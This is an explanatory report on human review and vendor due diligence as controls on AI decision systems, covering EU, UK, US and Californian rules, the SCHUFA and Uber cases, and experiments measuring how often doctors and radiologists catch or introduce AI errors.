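# Human review and vendor vetting as controls on AI: how they are done and how well they work

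## Human review points and vendor vetting, and how widely they are used

Human review and vendor vetting are controls on the artificial intelligence (AI) that organisations use to make or shape decisions. In human review, a person examines some of the AI's outputs and can change them. In vendor vetting, an organisation that buys AI from another company checks that company and its product before signing a contract and throughout the contract.

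Suppose a health insurer receives thousands of requests a week to pay for treatment, and buys a model that reads each one and recommends payment or refusal. The model's approvals take effect at once, but a nurse or doctor on the insurer's staff reviews every recommended refusal. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the company that sold the model is the vendor. The checks the insurer makes on the vendor before the purchase and during the contract are usually called due diligence.

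A review point is a set step in an automated process where a person must examine a decision or action, before or after it takes effect. The nurse's examination of a refusal is one example. Some review points cover every case of a certain kind, while others depend on a trigger. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists uncertainty in the model's output, high risk and sensitive contexts as typical triggers. The nurse is the reviewer, and if the nurse replaces or blocks the model's output, that is an override. The nurse is "in the loop" if no refusal is sent until the nurse has approved it. A supervisor is "on the loop" if refusals go out automatically while the supervisor watches the daily totals and steps in when they look odd.

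Reviewers can let a wrong refusal through or overturn a correct one. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. A common cause of a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers have measured this bias in many kinds of work.

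Figures from the health-policy research group KFF, quoted by Carroll (2025) in slides on insurers' use of AI, suggest that patient appeals cannot replace checks inside the insurer. The figures cover requests for prior authorisation, an insurer's agreement to pay before treatment starts, in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 81.7 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all refusals. The figures also do not separate AI-assisted refusals from the rest. But about 88 per cent of refusals went unchallenged, and the only check those patients could have had was one inside the insurer.

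### Where the two controls come from

Doubts about human review are much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation may add to the problems with human operators rather than remove them. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not automate and the job of watching the machine.

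People are bad at monitoring machines. Drawing on vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Operators who have spent years monitoring may also have lost their skills and become beginners again by the time something goes wrong and they have to take over. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work, which later operators would never acquire.

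It is also unclear what checking means when a plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot repeat the computer's reasoning at the computer's speed, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job, there is no clear reason why it should settle a disagreement with the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

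Some of the argument applies less to insurers. A nurse has time to read the file before a refusal is issued, while the operator of an unstable reactor has to act quickly. The nurse also has a queue of cases to work through, so the job is less monotonous than watching a dial that rarely moves. The point about skill still applies well, because someone who only checks the model's refusals gets little practice at assessing a request from scratch. The point about attention also applies if only a handful of refusals among hundreds are wrong.

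European data-protection law gave organisations a separate reason to involve a person in decisions. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive limited significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the General Data Protection Regulation kept those limits. Involving a person may take a decision outside them, so it matters whether that person does anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The Supervisor calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a formality.

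Much of the present method of vendor vetting comes from bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on validating models in May 2000. The Federal Reserve and OCC's broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) described two ways a model can cause harm. The model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for an unsuitable purpose. A vendor's own tests can never be enough because of the second risk. Under the guidance, vendors should therefore supply test results and state where using their product may be problematic, and banks should validate their own use of it. A bank that cannot see the vendor's code can still vary the inputs and observe the outputs, compare the product with another model, and track its results on the bank's own customers.

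Supervisors replaced that text in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the expectation that banks understand and monitor vendors' models, but it is not binding, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators had also issued separate guidance on outsourcing of every kind in 2008 and 2013, which they merged into the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). Its central principle is that a bank that outsources an activity remains fully responsible for how the other company performs it.

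### Good on paper, and good in operation

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation, which is useful for both human review and vendor vetting. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's controls over its financial reporting, a control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect material errors when people with the right authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which federal agencies follow, adds implementation between the two, meaning that somebody has put the control into use. It also states that a control with a faulty design cannot operate effectively, even if staff follow it faithfully.

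Suppose the insurer's procedure shows the nurse only a one-paragraph summary of each case, written by the model. If the model missed a line in the patient's record, the summary will probably omit it too, and a nurse who follows the procedure exactly will not find the mistake. This is a design fault. If the procedure instead gives the nurse the whole record and fifteen minutes to review it, but a backlog cuts the actual time to forty seconds, the design may be fine but the operation has failed. In both cases, the insurer's system logs a name, a time and an approval for every refusal, just as it would if the review point worked.

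Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem in control rooms. Managers made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Sign-offs are therefore fairly weak evidence. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from least to most convincing: asking the staff, watching them, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never sufficient. For the insurer, performing the control again would mean having a second clinician decide a sample of the same requests without seeing the first decisions. This is harder than in accounting, where an invoice either matches an order or does not. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a treatment is necessary, so some differences will reflect honest disagreement rather than failures of review.

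The same distinction applies to vetting. A buyer may require a risk assessment of every AI vendor and have a completed questionnaire for each, without anyone having tried the product on the buyer's own cases.

### How each control leans on the other

A vendor may release a model with known weaknesses because it expects its customers' staff to catch the errors. The customer may give its staff little time for review because it assumes the vendor has tested the model. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible for catching the errors. The EDPS warns of one part of this problem, that deployers and the people affected by the decisions may wrongly believe human operators will inevitably detect whatever goes wrong.

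Some invented numbers show how much can turn on it. If the model recommends *N* refusals, a share *e* of them is wrong, and reviewers have a catch rate of *c*, then the number of wrong refusals that reach patients is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a vendor's tests found that 2 per cent of refusals were wrong, and an insurer's reviewers catch half of the errors. Out of 10,000 refusals, 200 would be wrong and 100 of those would reach patients. But suppose the vendor ran its tests on other insurers' patients, and this insurer's patients are older and sicker, with 8 per cent of their refusals wrong. Then there would be 800 errors and 400 would reach patients, even though the reviewers work exactly as well as before. The reviewers would have to catch 87.5 per cent of the errors to bring the number back to 100.

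The formula is probably too optimistic, because it treats *e* and *c* as independent. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had run acceptably for a long time. If that holds for claims, a better model lowers the catch rate, and the insurer loses in review part of what it gains from careful vetting.

Financial incentives may have the same effect. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them, and may think the model is safe merely because its results look good for the institution. A wrong refusal saves an insurer money, at least at first, while a wrong approval costs it money and is likely to lead someone in the finance department to look for the cause.

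Each control can also provide information that is useful for the other. If a vendor admits that its model does badly on rare diseases, the insurer knows which refusals need the most careful review. Overrides, in turn, provide evidence about the vendor's product that isn't in its sales documents. But if nurses override only one refusal in 500, the model may be excellent or the nurses may have stopped checking, and the override rate alone can't show which.

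### How common each control is

The broadest recent figures on human review come from ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, which polled more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Thirty-six per cent said that people at their organisation approve most AI-generated actions before execution (review in the loop), 26 per cent that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 per cent that people intervene only when alerted to a possible problem. Twenty per cent did not know, which matters because work in these professions includes knowing how an organisation controls its systems. Among those who did know, about 45 per cent reported prior approval as the normal arrangement.

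Supervisors on the loop are useful only if they can stop the system in time. In the same poll, 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 per cent thought it could do so within an hour. The share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose from 28 to 38 per cent in a year, according to ISACA (2026), while a quarter had no active policy.

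The closest comparable survey on vendor vetting is AuditBoard's *New Research Finds Only 25 Percent of Organizations Report a Fully Implemented* (2025). AuditBoard, which sells risk and audit management software, ran it with Panterra Research among just over 400 audit, risk and compliance professionals in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Ninety-two per cent were confident that they could see where their organisation used third parties' AI, but only about two-thirds of organisations made formal, AI-specific risk assessments of outside models or vendors. A quarter had a fully implemented AI governance programme.

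AuditBoard interprets the gap between 92 per cent and two-thirds as overconfidence. The figures do not fully support that interpretation, since a firm can know exactly which vendors' AI it uses and still not assess it. AuditBoard also has a commercial interest in finding gaps that software might fill, but fewer than 15 per cent of its respondents said that the main problem was a lack of tools, while 44 per cent named unclear ownership as a leading obstacle. The two-thirds figure counts assessments of any quality, from a serious trial of the product to a form that the vendor filled in.

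The evidence is better for insurers, because regulators have surveyed them. Sixteen US states used their legal powers of examination to survey 93 health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025) reported that 84 per cent already used AI in some form. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) shows that, for individual health plans, 52 companies reported AI in approving prior-authorisation requests and only nine in denying them. This resembles the imagined insurer that lets the model approve requests and leaves refusals to people. Automation bias can still arise if staff see only the requests that a model has not approved, because they then know something about the model's assessment before they open the file.

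Few of these insurers could rely on human review alone, because much of their AI came partly or wholly from outside. They built 55 per cent of their models in-house with third-party components and 13 per cent jointly with a third party, and third parties built another 15 per cent. Nearly 92 per cent of the insurers had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's. When the states asked whether they audited their models, 59 companies said yes and 25 said no.

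## What laws and regulators require of review and vetting

Laws on human review mostly specify who the reviewer must be and what the reviewer must be able to do. None of the main laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and few require an organisation to show that its reviewers find errors. Rules on vetting come closer to requiring results. US bank supervisors, for example, expect banks to compare a vendor model's outputs with what later happened, but they no longer criticise banks merely for failing to do so.

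### Decisions with nobody in the loop

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to organisations across the EU since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the standard example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

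An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to make or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

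Article 22 may not apply if a person reviews the case before the decision is made. For decisions it does cover, review afterwards is a safeguard. The article does not specify how thorough either review must be.

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for breaching Article 22 and Article 13, which covers what organisations must tell people about the use of their data (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026), and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier,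 said a person should have reviewed the decisions first. The fine is the second largest under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026), and Uber plans to appeal. The case shows that a company can be fined heavily for lacking proper human review, but it shows less clearly what standard that review must meet.

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

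The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision by SCHUFA if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacks the information to do so.

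A vendor can thus become the legal decision-maker because of how its customer behaves, which is separate from any liability it may face in court for harm. Even if SCHUFA's contract with a bank described the score as one factor among many, that would not help SCHUFA much if the bank nearly always followed the score.

### A clerk who approves every score

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency like SCHUFA. A clerk opens each loan application, looks at the score and approves or rejects the loan as the score indicates. In a year, the clerk has never decided otherwise. The bank would like to treat these as human decisions, which would put them outside Article 22.

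The clerk probably doesn't change whether the agency's score counts as a decision. The score counts if the bank draws strongly on it, and a clerk who always follows the score is good evidence that the bank does. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment this way, saying that the scores counted as decisions even if people at the banks were involved, because those people followed the scores in almost every case.

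The judgment gives less guidance on the bank's own refusal, which is a separate decision. The court was ruling on the agency's score, so it did not set out what bank staff must do for their involvement to count. Its conclusion also depended heavily on the German court's account of how lenders use the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out.

Regulators' guidance goes further. In 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK, the British data-protection regulator, the ICO, summarised its own and its European counterparts' guidance, under which reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely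 automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The European Data Protection Supervisor takes much the same view.

So the clerk's approval probably does not take the bank's decisions outside Article 22. Perfect agreement with the scores does not settle the matter by itself, though. A clerk who reads every file for twenty minutes and agrees because the scores are right would produce the same list of approvals as one who clicks "confirm" after five seconds. The bank would therefore need other evidence of genuine assessment, such as written reasons or requests for missing documents.

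If the bank's refusals fall under Article 22, the bank needs one of the three permitted grounds. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also offer human intervention to customers who object. Having the same clerk confirm the refusal with another click would probably not meet that duty.

The bank's position would be less clear if it had built the scoring model itself. The court was concerned about circumvention because three parties were involved, and the company that knew how the score worked was not the one refusing the loan. If one company does both, that gap does not arise in the same way, and the case is more likely to depend on whether the clerk assesses anything.

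### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, although tighter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

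These duties apply only to solely automated decisions, which the law now defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, applies the same phrase to police and other law-enforcement bodies. The main test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, so a token check does not count.

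The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review an automated decision. Involvement determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the review at the intervention stage must be genuine and could change the result.

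The ICO's detailed guidance is still a draft. The ICO opened a consultation on it on 31 March 2026 and plans to use it in preparing a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. Organisations may need it, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

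The UK rule's specific safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences the result (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). A loan applicant whose file a clerk has properly considered therefore has fewer specific rights than one whose file nobody reviewed. That may be fair if the clerk catches mistakes. But if the clerk has authority and tries hard yet rarely notices them, the applicant loses the right to contest the decision under these rules and gains little. For public bodies, Huq turns to the Tameside duty, an older public law duty that requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.

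California's privacy regulations make a similar distinction. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which includes using its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The clerk who clicks "confirm" after five seconds would not count, even with formal authority to change the decision, because they have not analysed the output. But a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most of the errors.

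### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the deployer and the "provider", the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider is usually the vendor. High-risk systems include many that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Some of the measures may be part of the product, while the provider may leave others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

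- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of the technology, so the exception could be large.

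The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9 per cent of false matches get past both, but if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, 30 per cent do. Article 14 requires separate verification, but it does not expressly require the deployer to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

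The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. They must also keep the automatic logs they control, normally for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Deployers can otherwise organise their staff as they see fit.

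None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation that EUR-Lex published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a separate duty to support AI literacy among staff, and employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

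A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could buy a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and use it for years without having to follow Article 26. Vendors update their products often, so the number of systems that stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

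Article 14 comes closer than the GDPR to requiring effective review, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively. But providers can meet much of this requirement through instructions and interface design, before any reviewer has seen a case. The provision on automation bias is particularly limited, because reviewers who are aware of the bias can still accept wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether it is enough to require awareness instead of regulating the risk directly.

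It is also unclear what evidence a deployer will need. Companies tend to use an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the training or time. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody has explained how companies should meet the requirement or how authorities will enforce it.

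### The charge that review rules legitimise flawed systems

The best-known case against requiring human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security and allow governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line reviewer instead of the officials who chose the system or the company that sold it.

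Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it is suitable for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

Defenders of the newer rules can reply that these rules require more than a person's presence. Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, the ICO rejects rubber-stamping, and California requires actual analysis. These conditions give regulators something to check and rule out some of the worst arrangements, such as review by a junior employee who has no power to change the result.

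The reply answers only part of Green's criticism. Good review requires competence and authority, but an organisation can provide both without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch. If trained people with full authority still miss most errors, as Green's reading of the research suggests they often will, the arrangement would still comply with the newer rules. None of the three requires the evidence that Green would demand before the system goes into use. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well competent reviewers perform, which experiments can measure.

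### What financial firms must check about their vendors

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors issued revised guidance on models, known as SR 26-2. The OCC sent it to national banks with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which withdrew the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve), the OCC's handbook on models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

Under joint guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), banks generally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they may limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until it is validated. For a vendor's model, good practice includes understanding its design, development data and performance, and then comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough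 to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. This is more than most laws on human review require, because someone has to check whether the model is right.

The revised guidance is less demanding than the 2011 guidance, which called for a review of each model at least once a year, evidence from vendors about how they developed their products, and contingency plans in case a vendor's product became unavailable. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the new text sets no timetable for validation and does not explicitly require contingency plans. Although the guidance is not binding, supervisors can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

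The guidance excludes generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and ordinary rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. Banks are supposed to apply their general risk management to these tools. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The 2023 guidance on third parties from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC still applies when a bank buys a generative system, because its scope depends on the relationship with the supplier, not on the technology. It covers five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Under the guidance, banks should check a supplier more rigorously when it supports a critical activity. This guidance does not have the force of law either, and it is less specific about testing whether a model's answers are correct.

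The EU's binding counterpart is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Before signing a contract for digital services, a firm must assess the risks and carry out due diligence on the supplier. It must keep a register of these contracts and remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. For critical or important functions, it also needs an exit strategy and contractual rights to inspect and audit the supplier. DORA is meant to keep financial firms running through cyberattacks and technical failures, so a vendor with secure, reliable servers could pass a DORA review and still supply a model that wrongly rejects customers.

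### Government buyers

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memos for US federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. As issued, M-25-21 gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards included testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained human overseers and a way for people to appeal. Agencies were to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

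M-25-22 carried some of this into contracts by directing agencies to secure terms that let them monitor and evaluate a vendor's system, protect government data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Other public rules require one particular check on a product, such as the bias audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools. The federal memos covered more of the process. M-25-21 required testing that reflects how the agency will use the system, which matters for a benefits agency whose claimants differ from the people in the vendor's test data.

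## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

In the medical experiments where the rate can be calculated directly, reviewers corrected between a fifth and two-thirds of the AI's errors, but they also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Most of the wider research suggests that human review improves the results of a weak AI but often worsens those of a strong one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments, several of which used invented AI advice and far more errors than a deployer would tolerate. It is fairly good evidence that competent reviewers miss errors, but a poor guide to how many they would miss in a particular workplace.

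### Measuring both kinds of mistake

To measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly override its correct answers, researchers need to know which answers were right. Records from ordinary work seldom show this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites figures showing that people using RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, but researchers can't work out either rate from that figure alone.

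If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and reviewers have a catch rate of *c* and a wrongful override rate of *w*, the share of final decisions that are correct is

*a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more answers than they spoil. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that they wrongly override, then (1 − *a*) × *c* must be larger than *a* × *w*. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the catch rate must be more than nine times the wrongful override rate.

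In the insurer example, the model recommends 10,000 refusals, 200 of which are wrong. Nurses who catch half of the errors correct 100 refusals. If they also overturn 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct refusals, they add 98 mistakes, so the review reduces the total by only two. The insurer might reasonably want the review anyway, because refusing necessary treatment usually does more harm than paying for unnecessary treatment. Most of the experiments below, however, count all mistakes equally.

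### Doctors reviewing an AI that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but its recommendations were right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

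Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58 per cent of the errors. Guessing between the two possible answers would have caught about half.

The first block's results are less dramatic but perhaps more relevant to deployers. The AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, nine points more than participants scored with its help. These figures imply that participants wrongly overrode roughly a tenth of the AI's correct answers if they never caught its one error, and roughly a fifth if they always caught it.

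Few participants realised that the system was failing. Six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) said without prompting that its reliability had declined, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act includes a duty to suspend a risky system, but nobody has a reason to do so if reviewers correct individual mistakes without suspecting that something is wrong with the system.

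Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers often propose this to keep reviewers thinking for themselves. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that judging first reduces accuracy, because each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely, but there was no sign that it helped.

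In the group that judged first, the accuracy of first answers stayed about level throughout the experiment. Once the AI began to fail, these answers were more accurate than the final ones, so some participants must have given up a right answer. The group's confidence in its first answers also fell, although they were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI, which had an advertised accuracy of 96 per cent.

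The system in the experiment went from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, which few real systems do. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down. This makes it hard to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the confusing display. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information, but they worked in a quiet room without a waiting list, and real reviewers often have less time.

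### Experience helps, but not enough

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides the clearest measurement of both rates. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

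| Radiologists | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula above to the 40 test scans. Someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly, even though there were plenty of AI errors to catch.

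Experience greatly affected the catch rate but barely affected the wrongful override rate. This may be because radiologists often disagree slightly about BI-RADS categories, so some of these "wrongful" overrides may be disagreements that would arise without any AI.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the error rate was much higher than in systems that hospitals use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment also compared scans with right and wrong suggestions but did not test the radiologists without suggestions. Some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been difficult to read anyway.

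In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63 per cent of readings without AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced readers. Each group's percentages are based on 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers may be due to chance.

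An AI can also mislead reviewers by missing something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests a risk for any organisation whose staff look most closely at the cases a model has flagged.

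Many rules rely on training as the remedy, but there is little evidence about how much it helps. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. Despite their training, these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial did not include any.

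It is also unclear how much of this problem is specific to AI. In another experiment in the same review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds more widely, reviewers may have much the same problem when they check a senior colleague's decisions.

### When reviewers trust the AI too little

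Reviewers also make mistakes other than following bad advice. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely and asked them to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

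The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists' accuracy did not improve when they saw these predictions, but it did improve when they saw the clinical history. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions were based on the same X-ray the radiologists had read.

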